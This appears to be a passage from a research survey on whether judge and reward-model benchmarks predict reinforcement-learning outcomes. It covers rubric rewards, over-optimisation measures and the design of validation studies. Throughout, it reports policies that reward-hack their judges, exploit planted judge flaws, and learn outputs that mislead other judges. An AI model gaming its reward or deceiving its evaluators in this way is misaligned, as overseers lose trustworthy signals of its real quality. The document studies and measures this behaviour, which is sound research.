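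The table shows seven judges used with the same half-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training. Static accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang measured it on the policy's own solutions before training. The halfway step is the training step at which acceptance of wrong solutions had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%.

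| Judge | AUC | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Halfway step | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 19 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 19 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 39 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 25 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 44 | 30% |
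| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 26 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | Reached in one run of four | 33% |

The rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the policy's final accuracy is 0.93. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with five judges, ranking the judges by AUC gives the same order as ranking them by the policy's final accuracy, though three of the final accuracies are too close to tell apart. This is some of the best evidence that a judge's static accuracy can predict a training outcome.

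The benchmark score did, however, predict how much damage a judge would do. The best judge left the small policy where it started, and none of the judges clearly improved either policy. The judges may not be the reason the small policy didn't improve, since training it on the answer key brought no clear improvement either. But the larger policy gained 5.4 points with the answer key.

A judge's AUC was less useful for predicting when its acceptance of wrong solutions would rise than how far. Llama-3.2-3B reached the halfway step later than OLMo-2-7B, despite a much lower AUC. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, Wang found a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the eventual size of the rise. The correlation between AUC and the time of onset was 0.51, and its 95% interval included zero.

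#### Judges of different kinds

Static accuracy predicts training results less well when the judges differ in kind. In the matched runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a reasoning judge had slightly lower static agreement than a non-reasoning judge, but the reference judge gave far higher scores to the policies trained with the reasoning judge. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse under non-reasoning judges.

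They also trained judges to compare pairs of responses. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, but the policy trained with it collapsed in reference score. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%, and the policy trained with it kept a high reference score. As in the single-response runs, though, that policy had learned to produce outputs that mislead other judges.

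The single-response version of this failure appeared too late for a 600-step run to show it. The policies' reference scores rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then much faster.

#### Judges with one known flaw

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one known flaw at a time by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or praise for itself. They tried four features on each of two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

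Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the feature had been more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. If the feature is rare in a benchmark's stored responses, the flaw will hardly change the judge's accuracy on that benchmark.

### If the reference judge is wrong

Apart from the GSM8K experiment, most of this evidence depends on reference judges that are also language models. If a reference judge marked down the trained policy only for its style, its scores would diverge from the training judge's in the same way.

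Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias would shift the reference judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training judge's curve rises. This answers the objection only if the bias is constant, and they acknowledge that a reference judge's errors may change as the policy changes. For example, a judge that penalised length too heavily would give lower and lower scores to a policy whose answers were getting longer and better.

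The responses suggest that the decline in their science run was real. Late in training, every response reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against human experts on about 6,400 verdicts. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree, and some of the new credits that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs were probably correct.

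GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. It was also less accurate by the experts' standard, which makes the rise in its exploitation rate harder to dismiss. However, the experts labelled responses from GPT-4 models, and the panel may be less reliable on responses from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both runs, the reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. To test the two training judges in a way that depends less on a reference judge's opinion, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82.0% of the criteria it had accepted before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 69.8%. If GPT-5.5 made the deletions correctly, all of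 these acceptances are wrong.

A reference judge can also hide a decline, as it did in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues. A growing gap between two judges' scores is a useful warning, but the policy may not be improving even when there is no gap.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Comparing two judges on the same rubric reveals errors in applying it, which Mahmoud and colleagues call verifier failure. To find faults in the rubric itself, they had the panel compare the trained and untrained policies both with and without the rubric.

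In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
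| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised satisfaction of the inclusion criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested this explanation directly.

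The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either. The panel's judges had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions favour the untrained policy, which wrote much less.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding faults. Training raised the policy's score on HealthBench's own rubrics by almost half. When the panel judged without the rubric, its majority preferred the untrained policy on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24. Whether the policy improved depends on how much the reader values completeness over brevity, but the fall in factual correctness is a loss either way.

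A more accurate training judge still reduced the harm, because it added fewer of its own errors to those of the rubric. In separate ratings without the rubric, the overall score fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

Rubric-based training doesn't always produce this conflict. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a policy trained for document retrieval with a rubric based on expert knowledge. The policy's answers also improved according to two judges that did not use the rubric, one of them the small Mistral-7B.

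### Changing the training instead of the judge

Yang and colleagues reduced the divergence without replacing GPT-4o-mini. Their method, Rubric Dropout, randomly leaves a share f of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

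Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let δₖ be the verdict on a response minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies a response's expected advantage by 1 − f and adds noise with variance

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

The noise is largest for responses whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Responses that are slightly better on many criteria get a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work, but haven't shown that it is the cause.

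The table gives Claude's scores, in per cent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | No dropout | f ≈ 30% | f ≈ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
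| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the 8B science policy, dropping half the criteria raised the late score by 7.0 points. It also lowered the proxy–gold gap from 37.2 to 29.5 points and the overclaim fraction from 37.3% to 29.5%. The judge's static accuracy was the same in every run, so it can't explain the improvement.

The medical gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout and got late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, the second no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The 8B science gain is more than twice the 3.1-point difference between those two runs.

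Dropping groups of similar criteria together raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. In the 8B medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the late score slightly, to 27.7. Giving more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differed produced the worst result in that run, 27.0. This weighting should increase within-group spread, but it may also have concentrated training on the criteria that were easiest to exploit.

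Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout, because in every row the peak without dropout is higher than any of the late averages. But finding the peak requires a reference judge, and Claude's price per token was at least 20 times GPT-4o-mini's.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the stopping point without a reference judge, which they call the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses per prompt, and compute how probable those responses are under the policy with and without the rubric:

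Δ = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same average with the rubric)

Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with the rubric in its instructions. The responses written with the rubric are a good target by the rubric's standard. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without the rubric.

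Within each of the four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to find where the panel's score peaked. But the rubric defines the target, so Δ doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Δ was still moving towards zero at the end, although the panel preferred the untrained policy when it judged without the rubric.

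## What a better-validated test would measure

Another benchmark of the usual kind would probably rank judges much as the existing ones do. When Malik and colleagues scored their 17 PPO reward models on five benchmarks, the scores on every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.89. A better test has to measure something else. Researchers have proposed several candidates, but many need responses from the policy the developer intends to train, and no fixed dataset can supply those.

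### Scores on the policy's own responses

The smallest change to a benchmark is to replace its stored responses with samples from the policy. People or a reference judge label the samples once, and every candidate judge then scores the same set. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, this change barely improved the prediction of PPO results. Collecting more responses per prompt may help more, since they found that for a fixed labelling budget, adding responses worked better than adding prompts.

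The harm-aware accuracy proposed by Shang and colleagues also depends on the policy, because it uses the policy's average score as a cut-off. Estimating that average takes some extra sampling, but this needs little compute compared with a training run, and the same samples work for every candidate judge. Their weak correlations come from 156 training runs, three for each combination of four policies and 13 reward models.

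They also reported a number that may be more useful to a developer, who will train with only one judge. If G is the gain in true reward from training, the *regret* of choosing a judge by its score is

regret = 100 × (G_best − G_chosen) / G_best

If the best available judge gives a gain of 0.10 and the one with the highest benchmark score gives 0.08, the regret is 20%. A benchmark can have a mediocre correlation and a low regret if it ranks the top judges correctly. Choosing a judge by harm-aware accuracy usually led to lower regret than choosing by ordinary accuracy.

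A developer can measure within-group spread and saturation without labels. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracks the average standard deviation of scores within a group during training, and the share of groups in which it is zero. Almost all the tied groups occurred because every response satisfied the rubric's criteria, rather than because every response failed them. A developer can therefore look mainly for groups in which every response gets full marks.

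These figures are more useful for rejecting judges than for ranking them. The theorem on spread gives a reason to avoid a judge that ties nearly every group at the start of training. But in the medical runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a large rise in tied groups did not harm the policy.

### Mistakes among the highest-scoring responses

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how good a judge's favourite responses really are. Let u be a response's rank by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. The expected quality of the best-of-n choice is then

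V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

At n = 64, almost half of the weight in this integral falls on the top 1% of responses. Gui and colleagues therefore measure the *tail excess*, the average quality of the top-ranked responses minus the average quality of all responses. If it is negative, the top-ranked responses are worse on average than responses picked at random.

They calculated it for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using the top four of 32 responses to each prompt. It was negative in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of them in code generation. With InternLM2-7B as the judge, the program it scored highest out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one.

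Gui and colleagues then calculated the tail excess on half of the prompts and used the other half to check whether a smaller n gave better results. The tail excess identified those cases with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference that could be chance. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail excess also helps to choose n. But it can't reveal a flaw too rare for the sample. A problem confined to the top thousandth of responses has little effect on best-of-n until n is in the hundreds, so 32 responses per prompt give almost no information about it.

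These tests covered only best-of-n. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) raises a similar concern about reinforcement learning. Average rewards on held-out prompts can hide disagreements between the judge and the true reward among high-scoring responses. The paper therefore compares the full distributions of the two rewards.

For a rubric judge, the equivalent measure is the share of wrongly accepted criteria among the responses it scores highest. With 200 prompts and 32 samples each, someone would have to check the top four responses for each prompt, 800 in total, plus a random sample for comparison. Different judges score different responses highest, so each new judge needs some new labels.

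### The reasons behind a verdict

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so judges can choose correctly for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that judges often chose the better response but gave a flawed critique. In mathematics, by contrast, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

To detect this problem, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure called *Rationale Consistency* in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split human annotators' explanations into separate points and kept examples with three to seven points. The judge lists five reasons, and a language model matches them with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague reason can't earn credit several times. The judge's Rationale Consistency is the total match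 score divided by the number of human points, averaged over all examples.

One prompt asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred the second response, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but it praised the emoji and clearly labelled options and matched none of the expert's four points. The larger o3 model checked the length and the name, and matched three of them. An accuracy benchmark would mark both models correct. The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested had a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4.

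They also trained two judges from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one to give correct verdicts and the other to give correct verdicts for human-like reasons. They then used each judge to train the same policy. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy scored 69.1 with the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons, and 62.0 with the judge trained only on verdicts. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping intervals.

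This result doesn't show that Rationale Consistency predicts training outcomes better than accuracy does, because a developer using either measure would have chosen the same judge. The judge trained on reasons also scored higher on JudgeBench (82.0% to 75.7%) and RM-Bench (87.1% to 84.9%).

Lai and colleagues make a more direct comparison using an *F-score* (unrelated to F1), the share of examples in which the judge chooses correctly and its explanation matches a reference. Across the judges they used for training, the F-score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average result, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. One of these judges, RRM-32B, had ordinary accuracy but a very low F-score, and the policy trained with it collapsed. The published scores for the other six judges show a different pattern.

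| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | F-score, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-score still does better, but most of its advantage came from a single judge. Lai and colleagues also trained two of the other six judges specifically to give matching explanations, and all six started from Qwen3 models. The measure may be most useful for spotting a judge like RRM-32B. It can't assess a probe or a conventional reward model, since neither gives reasons.

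### The degree of over-optimisation

The strongest evidence for any of these measures comes from mathematics. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, sampled 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems and let 14 reward models choose among them. As n grows, they plot true reward and the judge's reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. If f is the fitted curve for true reward, g the curve for the judge's reward and k the largest value on the horizontal axis, the degree of over-optimisation is

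γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫₀ᵏ f(d) dd

γ is 0 when the curves coincide. If the judge's reward rises as g(d) = d while true reward follows f(d) = d(1 − 0.2d), then with 1,024 samples k is about 2.4 and γ is about 0.48, so the area between the curves is roughly half the area under the true-reward curve.

Kim and colleagues found that γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. It also tracked best-of-64 results closely, but that is weaker evidence because γ is itself derived from best-of-n.

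Each judge had to score 512,000 solutions. A rubric judge that makes a separate call for each of six criteria would need about 3.1 million calls, and without an answer key, a reference judge would have to supply the true reward. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a benchmark that predicts γ with little compute. They tried 16 designs, including these five.

| Correct solutions per problem | Incorrect solutions per problem | r² with γ |
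|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an unaligned version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an unaligned version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. Its correct solutions are written by humans and average 219 tokens, while its incorrect ones are written by machines and average 407, so a judge can often tell them apart by style and length. In the last design, the judge must score all three correct solutions above all three incorrect ones. Criterion-following benchmarks could copy this design with little effort by collecting from many models several responses that satisfy a criterion and several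 that don't.

The design that best predicts γ may not best predict training results. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues advise benchmark designers to use γ as a tool, not as the goal.

### Criteria that can still teach the policy something

A benchmark usually counts every criterion, or weights each by its importance. During training, a criterion contributes nothing to the differences within a group if every response satisfies it or none does. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, built a method called POW3R around this distinction. It gives more weight during training to criteria that separate the policy's current responses, but keeps the human weights for evaluation. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version for comparison, with the multiplier

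1 + 4η·p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that satisfies the criterion and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The multiplier is largest when half of the responses pass, and has no effect when all pass or all fail.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a more detailed model from educational testing. They give each criterion a difficulty b and a *discrimination* a, which describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. A response of quality z passes with probability P = Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The verdict's *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely it helps to locate z, is

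I(z) = a²·φ(a(z − b))² / [P(1 − P)]

where φ is the normal density. With a = 1, a criterion that responses of this quality pass half the time has an information of 0.64. If they pass it 98% of the time, the figure is about 0.12, and at 99.9% it is about 0.011. A judge's errors on the first kind of criterion matter far more to training, though a benchmark may count them all the same.

Both methods improved training. POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 25% to 40% of the steps. Yazdani and colleagues' method raised the average share of satisfied criteria by 1.7 points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy and roughly preserved GRPO's gains with two other policies. They ran each condition once. They also used the same information to choose which criteria to check, which halved the number judged while the score stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with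 full judging.

But these experiments changed how the reward combines verdicts and didn't compare judges, so they can't show that information predicts which judge will train the better policy. Calculating information from the candidate judge's own verdicts would also be misleading, because a judge that tossed a coin for each criterion would pass about half of the responses and get the highest possible value of p(1 − p). Yang and colleagues got their worst medical result when they gave extra weight to criteria on which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed. A safer measure would take p from a reference judge and weight the candidate's accuracy on each criterion by p(1 − p). Nobody seems to have tested that measure against training outcomes.

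The candidates differ a good deal in what they cost and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Measure | Labels it needs | Main evidence from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | One labelled set for each policy | Many runs, weak correlations |
| Spread and saturation | None | Mixed results from small sets of judges |
| Errors among top-scored responses | Some new labels for each judge | None for tail excess, which has only best-of-n tests |
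| Agreement with human reasons | Human explanations, or a strong model's | Two judges for Rationale Consistency, seven for the F-score |
| Degree of over-optimisation | An answer key or a reference judge | 14 reward models, in mathematics only |
| Information from each criterion | Reference verdicts on the policy's responses | Better training with the same judge, no comparison of judges |

### Designing the validation study

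To validate any of these measures, researchers would have to train the same policy with many different judges, keeping everything else fixed, including the prompts, algorithm, KL penalty and number of steps. The judges should all be good enough that a developer might choose them, because a few very poor ones can produce a high correlation by themselves.

The evaluator that grades the trained policies must be independent of the benchmark's labels. If GPT-4o both labels the benchmark and grades the policies, its preferences affect both the benchmark scores and the training results they are compared with. Frick and colleagues avoided a model judge by using human votes, and LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* says that only the choice of reward model could change the final ratings. A larger study could use models from families that supplied neither the labels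 nor the training judges, and have people check a sample of their grades.

Each policy needs at least two scores: how often it satisfies new criteria on new prompts, and its general quality as rated by graders who don't see the criteria. If a benchmark predicts the first score but not the second, it may still be a good test of judges, and researchers should look for the problem in the criteria first. They should also choose the checkpoints in advance and report both the peak and the final result, so that a judge can't benefit from a lucky stopping point.

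#### How many judges

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r across n judges. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives the 95% interval.

| Correlation | Judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87, as for best-of-16 on RewardBench 2 | 113 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
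| 0.5, a hypothetical result | 17 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| −0.5, as in the five-judge GRPO comparison | 5 | −0.96 to 0.68 |

The interval for five judges is so wide that it is consistent with almost any conclusion. The calculation assumes that the judges are independent and that scores and outcomes roughly follow a joint normal distribution. Rank correlations, such as the one for the five judges, have slightly wider intervals, and the approximation is crude at n = 5.

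The same transformation shows how large a study has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the 5% level, it needs about

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]²

judges. That comes to 29 for a correlation of 0.5, 14 for 0.7 and 85 for 0.3, and each judge means at least one training run. Showing that a new measure beats an old one is harder. To distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5, with a separate set of judges for each measure, would take nearly 160 judges per set. Testing both measures on the same judges would take fewer.

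Random variation between runs weakens the correlation. If true outcomes have a standard deviation of J across judges, and repeated runs with one judge have a standard deviation of e, averaging k seeds gives

observed r = true r × √[J² / (J² + e²/k)]

Suppose J and e are both 0.02, which is plausible for small policies, and the true correlation is 0.7. With one seed per judge, the observed correlation would be about 0.5, and the study would need about 30 judges and 30 runs. With three seeds per judge, the observed correlation would be 0.61, and the study would need only 19 judges but 57 runs. Extra judges are therefore a better use of compute than extra seeds for every judge. The study still needs several seeds for some judges to estimate e and to tell whether the top two policies really differ.

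Judges that share a base model count for less than independent ones. Suppose there are m judges per family, and two judges from one family have a correlation of ρ₁ in their benchmark scores and ρ₂ in their training outcomes. As a rough correction, the effective number of judges is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂]

If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.7, thirty judges from six families provide about as much information as ten independent judges. A correlation of 0.5 would then have an interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. Thirty fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 would be a poor basis for a general claim.

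### The case against demanding validation

The obvious objection is that training a policy with each judge would take too much compute. Frick and colleagues call a full training run the gold standard for testing a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. The RLBFF run took 864 node-hours, so runs of that size for 29 judges would take about 25,000. Smaller policies need much less compute. The runs by Xie and colleagues took nine to eleven hours each, so 29 of them, one after another, would take 11 to 13 days. Shang and colleagues did 156 runs, which shows that a university group can manage a study of this size. The benchmark's designers would also need to do the runs only once, and every developer who uses the benchmark would benefit.

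The objection that the result may hold only for the training recipe tested is harder to answer. The best judge can change with the starting policy, and Liu, Harrington and colleagues saw a ranking change when they shortened the answers. Designers could repeat the study on a second policy with a subset of the judges, and state which policies and algorithms the validation covers. Developers using a different recipe still wouldn't know whether the result applies to them.

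Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, questions the value of general benchmarks. Reward models built around one organisation's policies and products measure different things, so comparing them on a common test may have little use. Gehrmann also shows that specialised knowledge can matter a lot. On difficult English-to-Chinese translation pairs, CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, scored 86% and GPT-4o scored 80%. On Chinese-to-English pairs, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 77%. A developer training a translation system would learn more from a small test on the right language pair than from a well-validated general benchmark.

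Besides serving as training rewards, judges are used to compare finished models and to remove bad examples from datasets. These uses require correct verdicts on the responses at hand, which static accuracy measures directly. Asking for evidence that a benchmark's scores predict training results is fair only when its designers present the scores as a guide to choosing a training reward.

#### Screening judges more cheaply

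A short pilot run can expose a judge that gives tied scores within most groups or that the policy exploits right away, so a developer doesn't have to run a full training comparison for every candidate. But a pilot will miss slower failures. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge had no advantage yet after 50 steps, and in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the deceptive policies' scores rose sharply only after at least 700 steps.

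Best-of-n needs no training, and a developer can use it to reject a judge whose choices are no better than random. It is much less useful for ranking the judges that remain. Among the 14 reasonable reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment, those that did better in best-of-16 tended to produce worse policies under PPO. Larger samples provide limited help, because even with 1,024 responses per prompt, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most about 5.9 nats, and selection can't find a response the policy never writes.

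*PoEM* (2026) offers another shortcut, predicting the result of training on a new reward from policies already trained on other rewards. Its target was a policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A combination of policies trained on five smaller Skywork models recovered the whole gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the target than a second policy trained on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller models had learned from the same preference data, and a weighted sum of their scores explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores within a prompt. For nine reward models from other groups, the figure was 55%. The method therefore suits a new judge that resembles ones already tested, but an unusual judge would still need its own training run.
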